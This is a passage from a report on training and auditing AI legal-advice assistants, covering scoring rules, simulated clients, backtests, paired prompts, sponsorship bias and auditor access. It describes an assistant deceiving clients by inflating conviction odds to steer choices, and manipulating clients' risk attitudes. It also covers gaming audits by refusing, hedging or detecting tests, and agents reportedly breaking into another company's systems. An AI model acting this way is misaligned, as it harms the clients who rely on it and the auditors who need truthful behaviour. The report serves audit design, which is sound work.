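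A model could avoid a consistency penalty by answering "uncertain" or 50% every time. The Brier score discourages this. In the earlier example with strong and weak cases, always reporting 50% would give an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.185 for a model that distinguishes strong cases from weak ones (lower is better).

User approval is a harder problem, because developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of their answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A defendant hoping for acquittal would probably rate an answer that understated the chance of conviction as 30% above one that accurately put it at 45%. If such ratings outweighed the calibration reward, they could undo much of its effect.

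One remedy is to use user ratings only for qualities a user can judge, such as clarity, and not for the estimate. Another is to train on conversations in which the user objects to the estimate. When the user only expresses displeasure or restates an opinion, the model should earn the full reward only if it keeps its estimate. That rule alone would teach it to ignore people, so in other conversations the user should give a new fact, such as a witness's retraction, and the model should have to change its estimate to earn the reward. The developer would have to vary the users' tone in both kinds of conversation, with some users stating new facts angrily and others repeating old ones politely, or the model could learn to respond to tone.

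### A training set with simulated clients

Even a calibrated forecast doesn't settle whether a particular defendant should accept an offer. To train a model to advise on that decision, a developer could invent disputes with a known chance of losing and have another model play clients whose attitude to risk is fixed in advance. This proposal is untested, but its components have precedents. *DLawBench* used simulated clients to test legal interviews, and Buchanan and Foster trained a model to match chosen levels of risk aversion.

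Each client would have a hidden profile with a value for *a* (how the harm of a sentence grows with its length), any objection to a false confession, and facts to reveal only if asked. The assistant would interview the client and give advice, and the client would choose using only what the assistant had said. The reward would depend on how good that choice was under the hidden profile. With an 18-month offer and a 45% chance of 48 months at trial, the three defendants described earlier would lose the following amounts by choosing wrongly.

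| Value of *a* | Trial is as bad as | Loss from accepting | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15.3 months | 2.7 months | none |
| 1 | 21.6 months | none | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 | 28.2 months | none | 10.2 months |

If the three kinds of client were equally common, telling everyone to accept would leave them 0.9 months worse off on average, and telling everyone to refuse would leave them 4.6 months worse off. An assistant that found out each client's attitude would avoid these losses, so asking is worth up to 0.9 months per client. If the developer penalized the model by more than that for asking, to keep conversations short, the model would learn to recommend every such plea without asking. If there were no penalty, it would question even clients with a 12-month offer, who should all accept anyway. The training set needs a wide range of offers, so that asking is sometimes worthwhile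 and sometimes a waste of the client's time.

Rewarding an assistant when its clients choose well also rewards it for deceiving them. For example, a cautious client with an *a* of 1.5 might be so hopeful that he mentally halves any chance of conviction he hears. His break-even point is 23%, so he accepts the plea offer only if he believes the chance is higher than that. If the assistant honestly says 45%, he believes 22.5% and refuses, which leaves him 10.2 months worse off. If it says 50%, he believes 25% and accepts. Adding a Brier penalty barely discourages this lie, because exaggerating by 5 points raises the expected penalty by only 0.05² = 0.0025.

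Separating forecasting from advising would be better. One model would estimate the odds and be trained only on outcomes, and a second would explain them and receive no reward if it changed the number. This would also remove an incentive to steer people with close cases towards settlement. Only disputes that reach a verdict produce a score, and a 45% case has a much higher expected Brier loss than a 90% one, so a single model rewarded for both tasks could improve its record if more of the close cases settled. The advising model could still mislead clients through emphasis, so reviewers would have to check its explanations as well as the number.

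The assistant might also talk clients into an attitude to risk that makes its advice look right, for example by dwelling on prison until everyone sounds cautious. Fixing each client's profile before the conversation keeps the assistant from benefiting from this. The profiles should include some bold clients with small children and some cautious single clients, or the model will learn to guess a client's attitude from their family situation.

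Conditional recommendations need a different check, because a model could write meaningless conditions, such as "If the offer feels right to you, accept it." The developer could give the same written advice to all three clients and reward the model only if each client then made the choice that was best for them. Advice with empty conditions would earn no reward, and neither would advice that subtly pushed everyone towards the plea.

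The simulated clients are the weakest part of the design. A language model playing a frightened defendant may state its aims more clearly than a real defendant and follow advice more readily, and an assistant could learn to exploit patterns in its responses. Using several models as clients, and keeping some out of training, would make this harder. The simulation also treats each client's profile as correct by definition, although real defendants can be wrong about what they could bear. Before anyone relied on such an assistant, the developer would have to test it with people making realistic decisions and pay them according to the results, so that mistakes cost them money.

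## Auditing the advice

In the earlier example, where half of the defendants faced strong cases and half faced weak ones, an assistant that put everyone's chance of conviction at 45% would be perfectly calibrated. It would also lead all of them to accept the 18-month offer. Those facing weak cases would get sentences 8.4 months longer, on average, than if they had gone to trial, where their expected sentence is 9.6 months.

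An assistant with accurate numbers can also steer people by what it omits, for example by not warning a noncitizen defendant that a guilty plea could lead to deportation. An audit therefore needs several kinds of test to cover the forecast, the words around it and the choices people make after reading it.

| Test | Input | Measure | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Closed cases, with only what people knew at the time | Gap between forecasts and results | Settled cases have no verdict |
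| Paired prompts | Two versions of a question that differ in one detail | How often, and which way, the answer changes | A bias present in both versions goes unseen |
| Simulated clients | Invented people with fixed aims | Share who end up with the option that suits their aims | Models imitate people imperfectly |
| Randomised trial | Real people who get different advice at random | Understanding, fit with aims, regret | The stakes are usually small or imaginary |
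| Review of real conversations | Users' chats | Errors, omissions and pressure | Privacy, and gaps in what users report |

### Scoring forecasts by the choices they lead to

Calibration error can hide the most harmful mistakes. Suppose two assistants each tell 100 borrowers the deadline for answering a debt suit, and each is right 70 times. The first states 80% confidence every time. The second states 78% confidence in 90 answers, 70 of them right, and 99.9% confidence in the other ten, all of them wrong. Both have a calibration error of about 10 percentage points. But borrowers are most likely to rely on the ten answers given with 99.9% confidence, and could miss the deadline and lose their cases by default.

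*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which separates the two. It assumes that each user has a threshold *t*, the lowest confidence at which they would rely on an answer. Relying on a right answer earns 1 point, ignoring an answer earns 0, and relying on a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The score is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence *s* therefore scores *s* if it is right and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.8 points at 80% confidence and 5.9 points at 99.9%. The first assistant averages 0.32 points per answer and the second −0.19, so by this measure borrowers would do better to ignore the second one.

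Like the Brier score, the Behavioral Alignment Score is a proper scoring rule. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them now superseded, and all scored below zero on short factual questions. But a single wrong answer given with near-certainty can dominate the score, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes.

A defendant can't simply ignore a plea offer, so an audit of plea advice needs a different score. It could count the extra months defendants would serve on average because of a wrong forecast. Suppose a defendant faces 48 months if convicted at trial and accepts any offer shorter than the expected sentence. If the true chance of conviction is 45% but the assistant's estimate is 70%, the defendant will wrongly accept offers between 21.6 and 33.6 months, which are on average six months too long. If offers were spread evenly between 0 and 48 months, a quarter would fall in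 that range, so the error would add an average of 1.5 months per defendant. With offers spread this way, the measure ranks assistants in the same order as the Brier score.

Real offers are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most were close to 18 months, the 70% forecast would do no harm, because accepting is the better choice at both 45% and 70%. A forecast of 37% is much closer to the truth, but it would lead defendants to reject these offers and serve 3.6 months longer on average. Auditors should score forecasts against the offers that local prosecutors actually make.

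### Backtests on closed cases

In a backtest, the auditor gives the assistant closed cases and compares its forecasts with the results. The assistant must see only what a person could have known while the offer was open, and leaks of later information are easy to miss. Lera and colleagues avoided one such leak by calculating the win rates of judges and law firms only from cases that had ended before the suit in question began. A rate based on all cases would have included the result the model had to predict.

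A language model may also recognise the case. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), described below, reports that some models tested while preparing the audit could name the real case from a description of the facts. The researchers replaced the names, shifted the dates and changed each sum of money to between half and twice the original. A backtest can't alter sums so freely, because doubling a debt could change the odds. It is safer to use cases that closed after the model's training data ended.

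Backtests need many cases. The margin of error for an observed rate *p* in *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To check a 45% forecast to within 5 percentage points, *n* must be 0.45 × 0.55 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 380 resolved cases. With 100 cases, the margin would be nearly 10 points, so an observed rate of 45% would be compatible with a true rate of 37%, which is on the other side of the break-even point.

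Those 380 cases are enough to check one forecast in one group. Checking it for each combination of three case types and two user groups would take about 2,280 cases. A developer that relied on its own users' results could wait a very long time, because few defendants go to trial. At last year's federal rate, about 20,000 defendants would have to receive a 45% forecast before 380 of them reached a verdict. Results from past trials are easier to collect, but those trials are still an unrepresentative sample of disputes.

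Results should be split by group because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose the assistant forecasts a 45% chance of conviction for equal numbers of defendants with and without lawyers, and courts convict 35% of the first group and 55% of the second. The forecast looks perfect overall because 45% of all the defendants are convicted. But if a conviction at trial brings 48 months, defendants with lawyers have an expected sentence of 16.8 months and should refuse an 18-month offer. Relying on the forecast, they would expect 21.6 months and accept. Defendants without lawyers have an expected sentence of 26.4 months and should accept a 24-month offer, but the forecast would lead them to refuse it.

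As in *DLawBench*, a backtest should also include a second version of each case, written as the client would tell it.

### Changing one detail at a time

Auditors can use paired prompts, which differ in only one detail, on any kind of dispute because they don't have to know the verdict. That detail can be how the odds are framed, which side is asking, what the user hopes for or which company pays for the assistant. Answers also vary by chance, so auditors have to repeat identical prompts and subtract that variation. In the conversational tests by Zhang and colleagues, this leaves a difference of about 27 percentage points that framing can explain.

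If a user writes "I just want to go home" instead of "I want to fight this", the recommendation may legitimately change, because she has revealed something about her aims, but the estimated chance of conviction should stay the same. Auditors should score the estimate and the recommendation separately. They should record the size of each change as well as its direction, because if half the estimates rise by 10 points and half fall by 10, the average change is zero even though the assistant is unreliable.

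Sponsorship is worth testing in ordinary chatbots as well as those that insurers or creditors supply. OpenAI has been testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users, while Anthropic has said that Claude will carry none, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A debt settlement company would have an obvious reason to advertise to someone asking about a debt suit.

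Sponsors can strongly influence what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this with e-books, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with a chatbot and 22.4% with an ordinary search, and most didn't notice the steering, as Liu (2026) reports in *TourMart*. An advertiser that matched its product to the person might sway more people. But people may be more careful with a plea offer than with an e-book.

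Liu also proposes a way to measure commercial steering by travel assistants. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once after a message from an assistant that has been told it earns commission and once after a plain factual description. In 143 pairs, the assistant's message raised the acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points when one model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when another did. Auditors could run the same test with a simulated policyholder who reads an insurer's message about a settlement.

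The resulting figure is easy for a regulator to understand, but it needs careful interpretation. Liu used decisions that were already close, so the effect across all travellers would probably be smaller. A fixed rule also limited how far a message could sway the traveller. The two messages differed in style as well as motive, so a fairer comparison would use an equally fluent message from an assistant with no commission.

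### A bias that is the same for everyone

A model that leans the same way in both versions of a question will pass a paired test. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) found such a lean while looking for racial bias. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences from three American cities and wrote a second version of each with a legal flaw. The flaws ranged from small inconsistencies to unconstitutional police conduct and facts that ruled out the offence. They also varied the suspect's name and race.

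They then gave the reports to GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short or a detailed prompt, written for either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. The model produced more than 140,000 memos, each with a score for how strongly the case favoured prosecution. A score above 50 meant charges were the better option.

The suspect's race changed the score by less than half a point, so an audit that checked only for racial bias would have passed the model. But unless the flaw was severe, average scores stayed above 50 for almost every prompt and report. A person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods scored 70.9. The table, calculated from the study's regression estimates, shows how many points each kind of flaw took off the score.

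| Legal flaw | Detailed defence prompt | Short defence prompt | Detailed prosecution prompt | Short prosecution prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Severe | 35.2 | 15.0 | 31.7 | 27.7 |

Minor and moderate flaws hardly affected the model's recommendations. Even when a memo mentioned a legal problem, the model recommended prosecution 36% of the time. In one case, police had stopped a man for handing out flyers on a public pavement, searched him and found crack cocaine. The model recommended prosecution without pointing out that the search was probably illegal.

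The high scores alone aren't strong evidence of bias, because the defence prompts were meant to predict what the prosecutor would do, and a high score could be an accurate forecast. Pulvino and colleagues didn't compare the scores with what prosecutors decided in the 20 cases or with experienced lawyers' opinions. The short prompts also used a different scale from the detailed ones and didn't mention diversion programmes, which may explain some of the difference in results.

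The small effect of the flaws is more convincing, because a serious problem with the evidence ought to change the assessment. Auditors can test plea advice the same way, by adding an illegal search to a case file and checking that the estimated chance of conviction falls by a reasonable amount. They should also try this with short prompts, since many defendants will write only a few lines. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the study's numbers are a poor guide to current assistants.

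### Simulated clients

An auditor can use simulated clients to test a whole conversation against aims known in advance. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes such a test for shopping and travel assistants. The simulated users reveal some preferences only when the assistant asks. A second model checks each reply against the user's instructions and can send a conflicting reply back for rewriting up to five times.

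Suppose an auditor creates 200 simulated defendants, each with an 18-month plea offer and a 45% chance of conviction at trial. Half are cautious, with an *a* of 1.5, and should accept the offer. The other half fear the first weeks in prison most, have an *a* of 0.7 and should go to trial. After talking to the assistant, they choose as follows.

| Aims favour | Accepted | Refused | Chose against their aims |
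|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting (100 clients) | 94 | 6 | 6% |
| Going to trial (100 clients) | 30 | 70 | 30% |

In all, 164 of the 200 clients (82%) end up with the option that suits them. Of the 36 errors, 30 are towards settling. The gap between the two error rates is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A lean towards settling isn't always a fault, however. A client with an *a* of 0.7 loses 2.7 months by wrongly accepting, while a cautious one loses 10.2 months by wrongly refusing. Clients lose about 142 months in total from the 36 errors. They would lose about 232 months if the assistant made 18 errors in each direction, even though it would look fairer. Auditors should therefore report the size of the losses as well as the direction of the errors. The lean would be much harder to defend if it grew when the assistant's instructions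 came from a prosecutor's office.

The score also depends on the mix of clients. An assistant that told everyone to accept would score 50% in this test, but 100% if every client were cautious.

Simulated clients may not behave as the auditor intends. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that when models played users of a recommendation system, the traits describing how active a user was also affected what the user seemed to like. In a plea case, a client described as talkative might favor a trial more just because of that trait. The auditor can check for this by giving the client no advice, changing only the talkativeness, and seeing whether the client's choices change.

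### Trials with real people

A randomised trial could give some people the assistant's full answer, some a plain leaflet and some no help. Participants should record their aims before reading anything, so that the advice can't influence what they write. Afterwards, researchers can ask them to state the chance of losing, the break-even point and what happens if they refuse the offer, then compare each person's choice with their recorded aims. If 60% of people choose in line with their aims without the assistant, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%.

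Regret is harder to interpret, because a defendant who sensibly refuses a plea offer can still be convicted. Luck should even out between randomly assigned groups, so researchers should compare the groups' average regret instead of treating each regretted choice as evidence of bad advice.

Trials also need to measure what people do. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI gave more facts and opinions than human advisers and justified its recommendations more often, but donations did not clearly differ. The comparison with human advice was imperfect, because only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a person.

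Most trials of plea advice will have to use imaginary charges, because it would be wrong to give real defendants advice that researchers expected to be worse. Insurance appeals are a better place to start with real cases because the stakes are usually lower, results arrive sooner, and researchers could compare two versions of an assistant that both seem reasonable.

### What an audit of legal chatbots found

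Escher and colleagues based their audit on 65 court cases about people who had given unlicensed legal help with immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each case as a request from the person who had needed help, added two follow-up requests, and sent all three to 23 models released since 2023.

Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained what the courts had treated as legal advice. The share ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave more advice. About 81% of responses suggested a lawyer or another source of help, but for most models that share fell after the first message. A user who keeps talking is therefore less likely to be told to see a lawyer, perhaps just as the conversation reaches the offer.

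These figures measure whether the models gave advice, not whether the advice was good. They also don't measure how often real users get advice, because the researchers wrote the requests to invite it and sent them through the developers' programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps.

Four lawyers reviewed ten conversations each, and their comments are more useful for judging quality. In car accident cases, some chatbots failed to ask about neurological injuries, which people often overlook when they have broken bones. Some suggested opening demands that were too low. In foreclosure cases, chatbots explained how to stop a sale without asking about the owner's finances or whether selling the house would be better. A test of calibration would have missed all of these mistakes, though forty conversations are too few to estimate how common they are.

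### Reviewing real conversations

Only real conversations show what users ask and what they leave out. But prosecutors may be able to obtain them, so an audit that stored copies of plea conversations could harm the people it was meant to protect.

Auditors could run their checks on the developer's own systems and take away only totals, such as how often the assistant mentioned a filing deadline. They could include only users who had agreed to the audit, and delete the text after scoring it. Totals for very small groups should stay private, because a rare charge in a small county could identify someone.

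Auditors also need to know how the cases ended, and users who report this may not be typical. Suppose the assistant tells a group of defendants that they have a 45% chance of conviction at trial, and 45% of them are convicted. If those acquitted are twice as likely to report their verdicts, the conviction rate among the reports would be 29%, and the assistant would look far too pessimistic. Court records would avoid this problem, but matching them to conversations requires users' names or case numbers.

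Using a language model to review the conversations would leave people less to read, but language models are bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking medical notes that matched a consultation and removing, adding or changing a fact. When the automated reviewers compared a flawed note with the original note, they gave the flawed one a lower score 79% to 94% of the time if a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact had been removed. Guessing would achieve 50%.

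Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. It helped more to have the model list the facts from the consultation first and then look for each one in the note. The best version caught 37% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. For plea advice, the list could include the changed witness statement, the risk of deportation and the deadline. The method still missed most of the notes with omissions, so it can't replace human reviewers.

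### Who should audit, and what they need to see

Developers should run all of these tests themselves, but they have an interest in the results, as do insurers and prosecutors. Lawyers know what good advice looks like, but they compete with chatbots. An audit team could combine public defenders or legal-aid lawyers, who don't earn more when people avoid chatbots, with statisticians and people who have faced such offers. A regulator or court could choose the team and pay it with money from the developer.

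Outside auditors usually see only what developers allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors send questions and read the answers, from white-box access to a model's internal workings. Auditors may also need training data, documentation and logs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three similar levels of access, though for tests of dangerous abilities.

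How much access an audit needs depends on what it tests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small models to carry out three kinds of audit and varied the access, data and computing power available. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a system treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different question. Detecting lies by language models required some access to their internal workings, but looking deeper added little. The first two tests used small, purpose-built systems, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a commercial assistant.

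Auditors can run most tests of legal advice with only black-box access and permission to ask thousands of questions. To check for a hidden sponsor, they also need the company's instructions to the assistant and a record of when those instructions changed. That is a much smaller request than access to the model's internal workings, so a developer would have less reason to refuse it on grounds of trade secrecy.

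A nominally independent audit can still be too limited. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor of legal advice should be free to choose the questions and publish the results, with exceptions only for personal data and real security risks.

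Auditors should also publish their methods. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated an earlier set of sponsorship experiments and found three hidden implementation errors that the original paper's description had not ruled out.

### Passing the tests without helping users

A developer could get good results on each test by making the assistant less useful. Always answering "uncertain" would make it perfectly consistent in paired prompts. Refusing every legal question would give it a perfect score in the audit by Escher and colleagues, and adding "consult a lawyer" to every reply would raise its referral rate without helping anyone find one. Giving forecasts only in easy cases could improve its backtest results. Auditors should therefore report how often the assistant declined to answer, and count the harm to the people it left without an answer.

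A developer could also train the model on published test questions, or give auditors a better version than customers get. Some models can detect tests and might behave differently during them, even if the developer did nothing dishonest. Auditors can reduce these risks by keeping some cases secret, writing prompts in the style of real users and running unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts. They should repeat the tests after each major update, because a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

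Audits are most likely to miss an assistant whose average is high because it serves the easiest users well. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test clients write clearly and 95% of them end up with the option that suits their aims, while only 40% of the other 100 do. The overall figure is a reassuring 89.5%. If the audit set a minimum for each group, the developer would have to improve the advice for people who struggle to explain their case.
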